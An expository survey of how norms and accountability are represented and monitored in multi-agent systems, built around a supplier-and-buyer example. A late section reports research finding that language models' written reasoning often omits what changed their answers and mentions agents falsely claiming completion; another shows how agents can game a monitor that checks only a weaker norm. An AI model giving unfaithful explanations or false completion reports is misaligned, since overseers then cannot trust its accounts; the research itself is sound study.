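Singh suggests that authorisations suffice for acts within the organisation, which software can block. For conduct outside it, designers should use prohibitions and attach a sanction to each. The marketplace would therefore use authorisations for the orders that agents place through it and a prohibition on publishing a supplier's confidential prices on another site.

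### The states of a norm

A program can track a norm of this kind by recording which state it is in. Singh's life cycle has these main states:

- Conditional: the norm exists, but its antecedent has not come true.
- In force: the antecedent has come true.
- Suspended: the norm is on hold, for example because the subject has handed the task to someone else.
- Ended: the norm is satisfied, violated or void, depending on whether its antecedent and consequent came true.

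Events move a norm through most of these states without any further decision by the parties. For example, delivery brings B's duty to pay into force, and payment satisfies it. Other changes require a party to act. The party that owes something can cancel the commitment, though this may count as a violation, but only the other party can release it from the commitment. On day 9, B could agree to delivery on day 12, but S could not extend its own deadline. S could also delegate delivery to another supplier, and in Singh's account it may still have to answer to B if that supplier fails.

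Creating a commitment is also up to the party that will owe it. If a creditor sends a message announcing what somebody else has committed to do, Singh's advice is "Ignore!" Otherwise B could commit S to supplying it with sensors just by declaring that S owed them.

### The purchase as a dated log

The terms of the purchase become three commitments. The original wording sets no deadline for S to pay the $150, so a program could never establish that S had failed to pay. Suppose the parties allow five days.

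| Commitment | Who owes whom | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | S owes B | None | The sensors arrive by day 10 |
| Compensation | S owes B | S has violated Delivery | S pays $150 within five days of the violation |
| Payment | B owes S | The sensors arrive | B pays $1,500 within five days of their arrival |

The condition for Compensation refers to the state of another norm. This is how the notation handles contrary-to-duty obligations. S's violation of Delivery is a fact like any other, and a rule can respond to it without contradicting the duty that S broke. If S delivers on day 12, the log might run as follows:

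| Day | Event | Delivery | Compensation | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S offers these terms and B places the order | In force | Conditional | Conditional |
| End of 10 | The deadline passes without a delivery | Violated | In force: S owes $150 by day 15 | Conditional |
| 12 | The sensors arrive | Violated | In force | In force: B owes $1,500 by day 17 |
| 14 | S pays B $150 | Violated | Satisfied | In force |
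| 16 | B pays S $1,500 | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |

At the end, nobody owes anything, but S's missed deadline stays on the record as a violation, despite the late delivery and the $150. If the sensors had arrived on day 8, S would have satisfied Delivery, and Compensation would have ended without ever coming into force.

Writing the terms this precisely exposes choices that the parties may not have noticed. B owes $1,500 on day 12 because the condition for Payment is that the sensors arrive. If the condition had been that they arrive by day 10, B would have 100 sensors and no duty to pay for them. The terms also do not oblige S to deliver once the deadline has passed, and they do not let B refuse sensors that come a month late. If B fails to pay, the log will show a violation, but S has no right to compensation. If B sends $1,350 on day 14 and treats the two debts as settled, the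 program will report that neither party has paid in full unless the terms say that one debt can reduce the other.

Singh's lectures present a language called Cupid that computes the states of norms from dated events. In one example, a seller promises to ship goods within four days if the buyer accepts a quote and pays at least 90% of the price within four days. Two buyers, one of figs and one of pears, accept and pay on 2 June. The seller ships the figs on 3 June and never ships the pears. Cupid's queries list the commitment for the figs as met on 3 June and the one for the pears as violated on 7 June. A second commitment then gives the seller nine days to refund the pear buyer.

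In such a system, the program works out each norm's state from the events whenever somebody asks, so nobody has to update a status field. The seller's promise takes a few lines to specify. Cupid turns those lines into queries in SQL, the standard database language. The query that finds violated promises is 413 lines long, and the queries for all five states that Cupid distinguishes total 1,060 lines. Programmers writing such checks by hand would probably make mistakes, particularly where one deadline depends on another.

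### When each party keeps its own record

Relying on the log requires the marketplace to record every event. When two firms deal directly, each agent keeps its own record, and messages may cross. In Singh's example, Alice commits to deliver jam if Bob pays $12. Bob pays, but Alice cancels the offer before his payment reaches her. Bob's record now shows that Alice owes him jam, while Alice's shows no commitment.

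A mismatch is harmful only when the creditor counts on something that the debtor does not know it owes. Singh therefore requires only that any commitment in the creditor's record also appear in the debtor's once the relevant messages have arrived. As part of his solution, a creditor must tell the debtor when the condition has come true, and a debtor must tell the creditor when it has done what it promised.

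Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023) object in *Kiko* that earlier tools based on commitments either kept them in a central store or handled delayed messages inadequately. Kiko, their programming model, defines a purchase by the information in its messages. A buyer must know the price before it can send either "buy" or "reject", and either message settles the outcome. If a faulty program tries to send both, Kiko sends neither. The method works even when the network loses messages or delivers them out of order. It guarantees that the two agents have a coherent conversation, but a buyer that sends a valid "buy" may still fail to pay.

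### Other notations

SCIFF, a procedure for checking whether agents comply with the rules of a society, represents norms as expectations about events. Alberti, Gavanelli and colleagues describe it in a paper in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005). H marks an event that has happened, E an event that should happen and EN an event that should not. One of their rules concerns offers:

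H(offer at time T₀) → E(accept at time T₁) or E(refuse at time T₁), where T₁ ≤ T₀ + τ

In words, once a seller has made an offer, the buyer should accept or refuse it within τ units of time. SCIFF uses abduction, which means forming hypotheses to fit observations. Here the hypotheses are sets of expectations that fit the events so far and the society's rules. A violation occurs when an expected event (E) has not happened (H) by its deadline, or when an event expected not to happen (EN) does happen. Despite the name, these expectations are normative, because the event should happen but might not.

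"Or" suits the rule about offers, since the seller needs an answer but does not mind which, but it would be wrong for S's choice between delivering and paying $150. The expectations in SCIFF also belong to the society as a whole. A designer can name the buyer and seller in the description of an event, but the notation has no separate place for the party with the right to complain.

Policy languages describe what one agent may and must do. The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, or AOPL, has rules of the form "permitted if" and "obligatory if". A rule that begins with "normally" can have exceptions, and the author can state which of two such rules takes precedence. The laboratory could give B its spending limit in three lines:

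- r1: normally B is not permitted to place an order if the amount is above $2,000.
- r2: normally B is permitted to place an order if the laboratory has approved it.
- prefer(r2, r1).

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses AOPL in a program that draws up nurses' rosters under 20 policies. The program may violate a policy, but each violation adds penalty points. Understaffing a shift adds five points plus one for each missing nurse, so having one nurse on a shift that needs three adds seven. Splitting a nurse's weekly days off adds three. The program looks for the roster with the lowest total, and it also uses the penalties to explain its choices by showing what would have gone wrong with a different roster. The points record how much Merhout and Inclezan think each violation matters, but they do not give a nurse with split days off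 any claim against the hospital.

*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) describes a design for language-model agents in which norms are tokens that agents and people can hold. A burden represents an obligation, a permit a permission, and an embargo a prohibition. These terms come from an international standard for describing large computer systems that several organisations share. One participant can pass a burden to another, and the system records each transfer so that the burden can be traced back to a responsible person or organisation. Milosevic and Rabhi apply the design to a system that matches patients with clinical trials. Agents compare medical records with each trial's criteria, but only a physician can decide to enrol a patient.

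Tokens make it easy to see who currently has to do something, which is useful when agents hand tasks to one another. If S passed the delivery to a second supplier, the burden would move with the task. The parties would still have to decide whether B could complain to S, the second supplier or both.

The token design has the closest links to industry, because it builds on a standard firms can already use. Milosevic and Rabhi point to working multi-agent systems in mining, oil and gas, and manufacturing that include formal accountability mechanisms, but this is not evidence for the tokens in particular. Researchers have tried the other notations mainly on test cases, such as ocean instruments, nurses' rosters and the video game Pac-Man. The spending limits and supplier lists that payment firms now offer for agents amount to authorisations.

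### What is hard to write

Singh uses a realistic contract to show what a norm has to capture. A university juggling club agrees to perform at a dinner on 6 June 2003. The £160 fee consists of £30 for each of two jugglers, £10 for expenses and £90 for insurance. If the organisers cancel with at least 24 hours' notice, the club keeps £90 and returns the rest. These clauses would be easy to track, but the contract has no clause for cancellation at shorter notice.

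Other clauses are vague. If "poor weather" moves the event indoors, the club must refund the £10. It is liable for injuries to guests unless the organisers fail to provide a "suitable area". A designer could replace "poor weather" with a measurement, such as wind speed, but the jugglers might then have to perform outdoors in heavy rain because the wind was low. The designer could instead let somebody decide, so that the condition becomes "the organisers declare the weather poor". A program can track that, but it would be tracking the declaration rather than the weather, so the parties would have to trust whoever makes it.

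B and S face the same choice if they want to require that the sensors work. They could let the laboratory report faults within three days, but that would give it an easy way to avoid paying. They could appoint an independent tester, who might charge more than the $150 at stake. They could use a language model to assess the evidence cheaply, but both parties would have to agree in advance to accept the result.

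When norms conflict, a program needs a ranking to choose between them. In one puzzle that Hatschka and colleagues encode, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner when her child needs to go to hospital. Their program ranks the child's needs higher, so the solver gives up the dinner. The program can also weight duties so that several minor ones together outweigh a major one. Whoever writes the program has to supply these rankings beforehand and make every norm comparable with every other, which is difficult when the norms come from different institutions. The laboratory can rank its own instructions, but neither it nor the marketplace has any obvious right to decide whose rules come first for B.

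Norms about actions are also easier to write than norms about results. Hatschka and colleagues tested their method on a version of Pac-Man with the rule "Do not eat ghosts." The rule is short, but the program could only control which way Pac-Man moved, so they had to work out which moves from each position might lead to eating a ghost. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 0.03 ghosts per game, compared with 0.04 under an earlier system. It could not always avoid eating one, because two ghosts sometimes trapped it between them. Hatschka and colleagues give a harder example from ordinary life, "See to it that the child stays dry." A carer must not pour water on the child, and may also have to notice that it is about to rain.

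The notation usually leaves out a rule's purpose. In another of Singh's examples, a car insurer requires mechanics to get its approval before they order any part that costs more than $500. The formal norm contains a price, two actions and their required order, but not the insurer's reason for the rule, which is presumably to control costs. If a mechanic orders a $520 part without approval because a customer needs the car urgently, a program will correctly report a violation. The insurer can attach an explanation of the rule's purpose. This would not change the program's result, but it would help whoever has to decide what to do about the violation.

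## What does it mean for an agent to be accountable?

After a program reports that a mechanic has ordered a part without approval, the insurer still has to find out why, decide whether the reason is good enough and choose a response. If the insurer has the standing to do all this, the mechanic is accountable to it. Political scientists and lawyers have studied this relation closely, but Cranefield and Oren (2026) complain in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that researchers on multi-agent systems often rely on an intuitive idea of accountability without defining it.

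### Account-givers and account-takers

Definitions of accountability vary widely, even within one field. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 conceptions of it. But most definitions share a core. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship between an actor (the account-giver) and a forum (the account-taker). The account-giver has to explain and justify its conduct. The account-taker can ask questions and pass judgment, and the account-giver may face consequences.

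The relationship also has a domain, the set of activities that the account-taker may ask about. B may ask S why the sensors are late, but not why S gives another customer a discount.

The political scientist Thomas Schillemans, who compared research in six disciplines, divides the process into three phases:

1. Information: the account-giver reports what it did and how it turned out.
2. Debate: the account-taker asks for more, and the account-giver answers and defends itself.
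3. Judgment: the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides on any sanction.

Suppose the sensors arrive on day 12. S reports that its courier mislaid the parcel for two days. B asks why S sent no delay notice, and S answers that the courier had not told it about the problem. B then decides whether to accept this explanation and whether to buy from S again. A log of the purchase would include the missed deadline and the $150 payment but not this exchange.

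Judgment can lead to four kinds of remedy, which Cranefield and Oren take from Elizabeth Gibbons's writing on public services. Redress gives people what they should have had, compensation pays for the harm, and sanctions penalise whoever was at fault. The account-giver may also have to change its procedures so that the failure does not happen again. In the sensor purchase, the late delivery is redress, the $150 is compensation, a lower rating would be a sanction, and a change of courier might prevent another late delivery.

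The word "account" has two meanings that come from different institutions. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year. Those who lost its confidence could face a jury trial and penalties including death or exile. The steward of an estate had to show an auditor accurate books. The steward's figures had to meet a clear standard, while the officials had to persuade people who might disagree about what good conduct was. A log of B's orders is an account in the steward's sense. If B has to defend buying a $3,000 freezer overnight, it also needs an account in the Athenian sense.

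### Responsibility, transparency, liability and blame

People use several other words almost interchangeably with accountability, but they can come apart in a single late delivery.

| Term | Meaning | In the late delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for a task | Having the job of getting something done | S had to get the sensors to B by day 10 |
| Responsibility for an outcome | Having caused it | The courier mislaid the parcel |
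| Transparency | Making information about one's conduct available | S lets B see the tracking data |
| Liability | Being subject to consequences that a rule attaches to an event | S owes $150, whatever caused the delay |
| Blame | A judgment that someone acted wrongly | B concludes that S knew the courier was unreliable |
| Accountability | Having to explain oneself to someone who can judge and respond | B can demand an explanation from S and act on it |

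A person can cause something without being accountable for it. The political scientist Melvin Dubnick imagines someone who leaves a seat empty on a bus, which lets two strangers sit together, fall in love and marry. That person is partly responsible for the marriage, but nobody can demand that they explain it. Businesses separate responsibility from accountability in charts that list who does what. Several people may be responsible for carrying out an activity, but only one is accountable for it, and that person has the authority to say yes or no.

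Transparency can also exist without accountability. Jonathan Fox, reviewing studies of public institutions, found that neither necessarily produces the other. An institution may publish its records and refuse to answer questions about them. Fox calls accountability "soft" when people can demand answers and "hard" when somebody can also impose sanctions or require compensation. A marketplace that published every agent's logs but gave buyers no way to question a seller would offer neither kind of accountability.

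### Who may call whom to account

In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) base accountability on the account-taker's standing to expect certain conduct from the account-giver. They regard norms and accountability as inseparable and criticise computer scientists for reducing accountability to tracing or penalties.

Tracing who performed an act helps with accountability, but Chopra and Singh argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A hospital is accountable to a patient for a leak of private records even if nobody can trace the attacker. If Alice gets Bob to do something that she is forbidden to do, a perfect record of who did it may point to Bob, but Alice is still accountable for violating the norm.

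Their argument about penalties uses the example of a nurse who may not give a patient a controlled drug without a doctor's prescription, and who loses a bonus for doing so. If accountability were just the risk of losing the bonus, the nurse could break the rule, lose the bonus and owe nobody an explanation. Likewise, if the terms let S choose between delivering and paying $150, S would have nothing to explain once it had paid. But if the patient's heart stops and the nurse knows that nobody would punish an attempt to help, the chance of a penalty is zero, and the nurse still has to account for giving the drug and may win praise for it.

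Accountability also differs from blame. Chopra and Singh adapt an example in which a finance company uses an algorithm to approve mortgages. The algorithm ignores race but rejects creditworthy Black applicants. A regulator demands an explanation and finds that the company broke no rule, did not foresee the result and was not negligent. The company was accountable throughout but not to blame. The regulator may still tighten the rules on discrimination and require lenders to report their results every quarter. The company would then have to change its algorithm or risk breaking the new rules.

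On this view, a directed norm, which one named party owes to another, determines who may ask for an explanation. If B pays late, S may demand one. If B places a $3,000 order, the laboratory may demand one, but S may not, because B never owed S compliance with the laboratory's limit. Sometimes B may have to explain the same act to both. If B cannot pay for the sensors because it has spent the budget on something else, S can ask about the unpaid bill and the laboratory can ask about the spending, and B might have a good answer for only one of them.

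### What norms leave out

Cranefield and Oren agree that norms and commitments matter for accountability, but argue that they are not enough. A norm may entitle B to an explanation even though S's software kept no record of its decisions and cannot answer questions about them. Designers can use Chopra and Singh's account to determine who is entitled to what, while Cranefield and Oren ask what an agent must be able to do for that entitlement to be useful. The two positions are therefore easier to combine than the criticism suggests.

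The first requirement is that an agent keep a record of what it knew when it made a decision, which options it considered, why it chose one, and what happened. It has to decide how much detail to keep before knowing what anyone will ask. Privacy complicates this decision, because an agent may be working for several clients at once. For example, S might have sent B's parcel late because another customer's order was more urgent, and S may have promised to keep that confidential.

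The account-taker needs to know when to ask for an explanation. Cranefield and Oren imagine a taxi driver who estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport. A passenger who arrives after 25 minutes has no complaint, although a faster trip was possible. If the taxi is 31 minutes late, the passenger has grounds to demand an explanation, but asking may not be worth the trouble unless the delay meant missing an expensive flight. Agents should judge one another against an acceptable standard, not the best possible result. They should also weigh the effort of an inquiry against benefits that may go mostly to other people, such as future passengers.

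An explanation must suit whoever receives it. A complete record may satisfy another program but will overwhelm a person, so the agent has to select and summarise. The account-taker can then ask why the agent acted as it did and what it would have done in different circumstances. *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, by Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, lists this dialogue among the basic requirements for an accountable agent. The agent must also understand what others expect of it and be able to change its plans or norms afterwards. If its actions affect people, it needs information about their values too.

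Judging the answer can be difficult because any agent could blame its failures on bad luck. Human institutions deal with this by appealing to best practice. A city whose drains can handle a once-in-20-years storm may escape criticism when a once-in-100-years storm floods it, if other cities build to the same standard. Cranefield and Oren ask how agents could represent such a standard and how it should change over time. They pose these questions as part of a research agenda and do not present a working system.

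### Five principles for accepting goals

Some parts of the process already exist in software. Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio (2017), in *Computational Accountability and Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, set out to build systems in which it is always possible to establish who is accountable. They propose five principles:

1. Everything for which agents may be accountable takes place within a single organisation.
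2. An agent can join only by taking on a role that the organisation defines.
3. Before it takes on a role, it must know what powers the role brings.
4. It is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
5. It may state what it needs in order to achieve a goal, and the organisation may accept or reject these conditions.

They explain the need for these principles with the example of a house under construction. One worker prepares a wall, and another has agreed to paint it white for a fixed price. The first worker fills the holes with dark filler left over from another job. The wall is ready, as the contract required, but the painter now needs more paint and cannot finish at the agreed price. The painter never asked for a light surface, and the first worker never asked whether the colour mattered, so it is hard to say who is accountable.

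Under the principles, the painter would have asked for a white wall as a condition of accepting the job. If the organisation agreed, it would have added this condition to the first worker's goal. Using dark filler would then violate a condition the first worker had accepted, and that worker would be accountable for the unfinished painting as well.

Baldoni and colleagues turn the principles into a protocol, ADOPT. An agent commits to playing a role if the organisation admits it, and to using the powers of that role when the organisation asks. The organisation then proposes a goal, and commits to assigning it and supplying what the agent needs if the agent accepts. An agent that accepts commits to achieving the goal on those terms. This suits open systems, where the organisation cannot inspect an agent's code to check its competence. If the agent lacks an ability its role requires, it is accountable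 because it committed itself anyway.

The first three principles follow from the structure of the protocol. The fourth depends on how the exchange unfolds, so Baldoni and colleagues use model checking, in which software examines every possible run, to verify that the organisation never assigns a goal that an agent has not accepted. *Computational accountability in MAS organizations with ADOPT* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2018) also describes an implemented case study.

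This clarity has drawbacks. An agent that accepts an impossible goal because it didn't ask for everything it needed is accountable, since it told the organisation that the goal was possible. In the example, a painter who forgot to mention the colour of the wall would bear the loss. The rule therefore favours agents experienced enough to know what can go wrong. The fourth principle also leaves out harm that nobody mentioned. Under this principle, a worker who accepted only the goal of preparing a wall would not be accountable for blocking a neighbour's drive.

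### When an account triggers a repair

In later work, Baldoni and colleagues use accounts mainly to help a system recover. If an agent tried its best and failed because of something outside its control, it is more useful to get information about the failure to whoever can deal with it, because sanctioning the agent does little good.

In Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in multi-agent organizations*, an accountability agreement has the form A(x, y, r, u). The account-giver x owes the account-taker y an account of task u once condition r holds. For example, a bakery's process might be written as follows:

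(knead ∧ heat the oven) · bake · sell

The symbol ∧ means that both tasks must happen, in either order, and the dot means "and later". Harold, who owns the bakery, could agree to give a customer an account of the whole process once she has placed an order. But his employees do the work, so he can't guarantee that account unless they owe accounts to him. Baldoni and colleagues therefore require the agreements to form chains that end with the agents responsible for each task. In one example, Sheila, who sells the bread, needs to know what flour went into it to set the price. She asks Bart, who baked it, and Bart asks Mike, who kneaded the dough.

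Baldoni and colleagues prove that if such chains cover a whole task, an account of any failure within it can reach the agent in charge of recovery. The proof concerns the structure of the agreements, which does not ensure that agents meet their obligation to report or that their reports are true.

They implemented the agreements in JaCaMo, a platform for programming organisations of agents, and added a way to report failure because the standard version let agents mark a goal as achieved but not as failed. In one of their examples, a contractor that fails to prepare a building site must report an error code. If the code indicates a flood, an engineer drains the site and construction continues. If it indicates archaeological remains, the engineer removes them and the contractor starts the site preparation again. In another example, two lorries are travelling to the same destination. When one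 is late, the driver of the other may ask why and can then avoid the roads that caused the delay.

In *Exceptions and Accountability for Robust Applications of JaCaMo*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues distinguish these requests from the handling of exceptions, which are problems that designers foresee and plan for. Their example is a factory that makes metal plates. If a motor fails, one agent reports the motor's number and another schedules the repair. A supervising agent can also ask at any time how many plates are waiting on the feed belt. The supervisor slows production when ten or fewer remain and stops it when there are none.

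These programs show that agents can pass accounts along a chain and act on them, but not how much more often a system recovers than it would with another design. Cranefield and Oren consider the approach well founded for the information phase, but point out that it assumes fairly similar agents with a shared view of the task, for whom a single report is enough. Agents that have different owners and follow different norms will often need a debate as well.

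### A late delivery after an earthquake

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the full process with a fictional relief operation. Several countries have sent robots and drones to an earthquake zone, where a human operator supervises them. A supply robot on its way to the injured blocks a rescue robot on a narrow route. Rescue has priority, so the supply robot takes another route, which should add an hour to the trip. On the way it meets debris that is not on its map, and another robot has to come and clear it. The supplies are delayed by several more hours, and the injured people get much worse.

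The operator asks the supply robot for an account, and it produces its planned path. The operator asks why it did not take a more direct route, and it answers that the rescue robot was in the way. The rescue robot confirms that it was carrying out an urgent rescue, and the operator accepts this. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a special mapping flight. It replies that, under its norm, a robot should request a flight only if its mission has priority above 5 and its map is at least a day old. The mission was important enough, but the map was only two hours old.

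The supply robot had followed its norms, so a program that looked only for violations would have found nothing. The operator found the problem, which was in the norm itself, by asking about an option the robot had not taken. The operator then lowered the age limit for maps to one hour, which would have allowed the robot to request a flight. A large drone took the urgent supplies to the injured. The operator also told the mapping drones to fly more often for the next week, which they could do only by postponing maintenance.

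The next day is much colder, and a mapping drone loses power and falls. The operator's supervisor asks for an explanation and learns that the drone's battery check did not account for temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The operator then gives every drone a new check. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. The supervisor traces the failure to the postponed maintenance and finds that the operator had not consulted a technician. A new norm now requires such a consultation.

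The operator therefore had to answer for a remedy from an earlier inquiry. Cranefield and Oren also warn that every inquiry may add another rule, as at universities, where academics complain about growing paperwork. Perhaps only the drones from warm countries needed the new battery check. Applying a remedy only to the agents that need it would be less of a burden, but the operator would have to know which agents those are.

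The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence that real robots would give such useful answers. It also has a clear chain of command, in which everybody accepts that the operator may question the robots and change their norms, and that the supervisor may question the operator.

### Accountability without an authority

Many open systems have no legislator or enforcer whose authority every agent accepts. In *Norms and accountability in multi-agent societies*, Kibble (2007) asks how agents can sustain norms without one. He proposes peer pressure, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Heath's view that people who follow norms are also disposed to punish those who do not. If enough agents behave this way, even an agent that cares only about its own interests has a reason to comply.

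Kibble suggests two penalties that an agent can impose without anyone's permission. In ostracism, the agent refuses messages from an offender for a fixed time, or until the offender provides the justification it requested. In blacklisting, the agent reports the offence to other agents it trusts, and they decide whether to act. B could refuse to deal with S until S explained the late delivery, and could warn the agents of other laboratories.

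An agent should have the chance to explain itself before others punish it, because its behaviour alone may not show whether it broke a norm deliberately, follows different norms or misunderstood. Kibble distinguishes an explanation, which refers to an agent's goals, from a justification, which also appeals to norms. In an old story, a bank robber asked why he robs banks replies, "That's where the money is." His answer explains the robberies but does not justify them. If he had said that the banks had ruined him by seizing the family farm, he would have offered a justification, which others could accept or reject.

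Kibble outlines how an agent might represent norms, but he does not test whether peer pressure works. That probably depends on how easily the parties can replace each other. If ten suppliers sell the same sensors, B can easily stop dealing with S, so S has a reason to explain itself. If S is the only supplier, a boycott would hurt the laboratory more. A dishonest agent could also use blacklisting against a competitor. Agents that receive a warning therefore need some way to check it, and the accused agent needs a way to reply, so the group begins to build the kind of institution it lacked.

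### Can software be accountable if it feels nothing?

Kibble points out that people often enforce social norms by making offenders feel ashamed, and that this will not work on software. A fine doesn't hurt a program either. Sceptics conclude that software cannot really be accountable, since the threat of consequences gives it no reason to behave well.

One answer is that the consequences can fall on the agent's principal. If other agents ostracise S, the supplier loses sales, and the people who run it may repair or replace their software. Another is that accountability has purposes besides deterrence. Bovens lists three in public life: controlling the government, preventing concentrations of power and helping officials learn. Learning does not require anyone to suffer. In the relief operation, every drone received the new battery check at once, whereas a human workforce could not all learn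 a lesson at the same moment.

Cranefield and Oren suggest that a rational agent will put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. That holds only if the agent is designed to take sanctions into account. They also argue that software could avoid a known drawback of accountability, which is that people become overcautious when they expect to answer for their decisions. But this argument applies to agents designed to be rational in the way it assumes, whereas language models learn from human writing and may pick up human caution from it.

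A software agent can therefore take part in the information and debate phases and undergo some of the remedies. It cannot pay compensation with its own money or regret what it did. If B wrongly spends $3,000, the laboratory can question B and correct its instructions, but S will seek the money from the laboratory.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An agent may answer every question and still give reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. In the earthquake scenario, the supply robot chooses its actions by applying stored norms, so it can record which norm it applied. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, and the explanation may sound right without describing what led to the action.

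Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases in which the hint changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%, so someone reading the reasoning would usually not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

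Other research compares a model's explanation with its internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school.

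Models have some ability to detect their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. All these models are older than those in use in late 2026, so the rates may have changed.

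Accounts of what an agent did can also be wrong, like the false claims of completion in the SpecHarness experiments. These errors are easier to catch because anyone with access can inspect the result.

How much a false reason matters depends on what the account-taker wants to use it for. If B says it bought a freezer because the old one had failed, the laboratory can check the temperature log. The purchase may be justified even if something else prompted it. But a remedy has to address the real cause. The operator in the earthquake zone changed the rule on maps because the supply robot had given it as the reason for a late delivery. If the robot had made up that reason, the new rule would not have made another late delivery less likely.

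The laboratory can test B's explanation by giving a copy of B the same situation several times, but with a working freezer. If the copy still orders a new freezer most of the time, the failure probably was not B's reason. S cannot run this test because it has no copy of B and no right to inspect one. It has to check what B says against evidence they can both see, such as payment records and delivery scans.

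## How are violations detected, and who answers for them?

B and S also need shared evidence that a violation occurred. A monitor, which can be a program or a person, establishes this by comparing conduct with norms. To report a violation, the monitor needs to know which norm was in force, what happened and who did it.

A monitor can be wrong about which deadline applies, when the goods arrived, or who the supplier was. Suppose the sensors seem to arrive on day 12, after the deadline. If B had agreed on day 9 to wait and the monitor missed that message, it would report a violation of a deadline that no longer applied. If the courier's scanner had the wrong date, the delivery might have been on time. If another supplier had traded under S's name, the monitor would report the wrong party.

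Slavkovik and colleagues propose that an institution keep a record of each event, with the actor, the act, the time, the circumstances and the evidence. The record also includes the agent's account of what happened and any argument in its defence. If the circumstances turn out to be different from those recorded, the institution reassesses which norms applied and notes the change instead of overwriting its first finding.

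### Monitors that cannot see everything

Much of the earlier research on norms assumed that monitors see everything. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, drop this assumption and describe a monitor by what it cannot tell apart. If r is the actual history of events, m(r) is the set of histories that the monitor considers possible. A norm N is the set of histories in which everyone behaves as they should. The monitor can then give three answers:

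- Violation, if every history in m(r) breaks the norm.
- Compliance, if every history in m(r) keeps it.
- Undecided, if m(r) contains some of each.

A monitor is sound if it never reports a violation that did not occur, and complete if it reports every violation that did. Bulling and colleagues call it sufficient if it is both.

Several monitors can together detect a violation that none of them could detect alone. S must pay B $150 if it delivers late, so it violates this norm only if it is late and does not pay. The courier's records show that the parcel was late, but not whether S paid. The bank's records show that S paid nothing, but not whether it owed anything. Combining the records leaves only the histories that fit both, and S breaks the norm in all of them.

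Bulling and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must never be on the narrow stretch together. A monitor that checks only whether the car from the right gets through first will miss cases where both cars enter and leave at the same time. Three monitors, each watching for one kind of forbidden move, together detect every violation. In general, checking whether a given combination of monitors is sufficient is a PSPACE-complete problem. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, such as finding a useful social law.

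The monitors that Bulling and colleagues build are always sound because they never rule out the true history. This depends on accurate observation. A camera that misreads a number plate may rule out the true history, and its owner may then confidently accuse an innocent driver.

### Replacing a norm with one that can be checked

Better monitors may be too expensive or impossible to build. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) instead replace the norm with one the existing monitor can enforce. In their example, the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 mph, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The only camera can tell whether a car is going faster than 70, so it can enforce a rule against exceeding 70 but not the real limit. Enforcing this rule catches every car at 80, misses every car at 70, and fines no driver at 60.

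The replacement is deliberately weaker than the original. Every violation of the new norm must also be a violation of the old one, so the monitor will miss some offenders but never accuse anyone wrongly. To weaken an obligation, Alechina and colleagues change its three parts:

- The condition that triggers the obligation becomes narrower.
- The range of results that count as fulfilling it becomes wider.
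- The event that counts as the deadline becomes narrower, so that the monitor recognises a deadline only when it has certainly passed.

They prove that any other replacement of this kind would miss at least as many violations as the one their method produces. The computation can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but designers can do it before the system starts.

For the sensor purchase, "S must deliver 100 working sensors by day 10" could become "the courier must scan a parcel from S at the laboratory by day 10". If couriers scan every parcel they deliver, S cannot break the new norm while keeping the original. If they sometimes forget to scan one, the marketplace may penalise S for a delivery it made on time.

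A scan does not show what a parcel contains, so a dishonest supplier could satisfy the weaker norm with an empty box. Alechina and colleagues point out that agents need to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply, but an agent that knows the norm requires only a scan can aim just to get a parcel scanned. The marketplace could limit this danger by automatically penalizing violations of the weaker norm and keeping the original norm as grounds for a complaint. B's laboratory will soon find out if the box is empty and can then complain, even if the marketplace's software cannot detect the violation.

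### How much detection deters a violation?

Suppose S saves $60 by using a slow courier that delivers late, but has to pay $150 if the marketplace establishes that the delivery was late. If the chance of this is q, S pays an average penalty of $150q for delivering late, so S is better off delivering on time only if 150q > 60, or q > 0.4.

The calculation assumes that S cares only about its average profit, knows q and has no reputation to lose. It also assumes that S always pays when caught and never pays for a punctual delivery. These last two assumptions are easy to relax:

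- If the marketplace detects 90% of late deliveries but collects the money in only 40% of those cases, the chance that S pays is 0.36, and delivering late is profitable.
- If the marketplace wrongly charges S for a punctual delivery with chance f, punctuality has an average cost of $150 × f. S is then deterred only if q − f exceeds 0.4.

False accusations therefore weaken deterrence, because S gains less by behaving well. A larger penalty can make up for poor detection. With a $600 penalty and no false accusations, a detection rate just above 10% would be enough. But a wrongly accused supplier would also lose four times as much.

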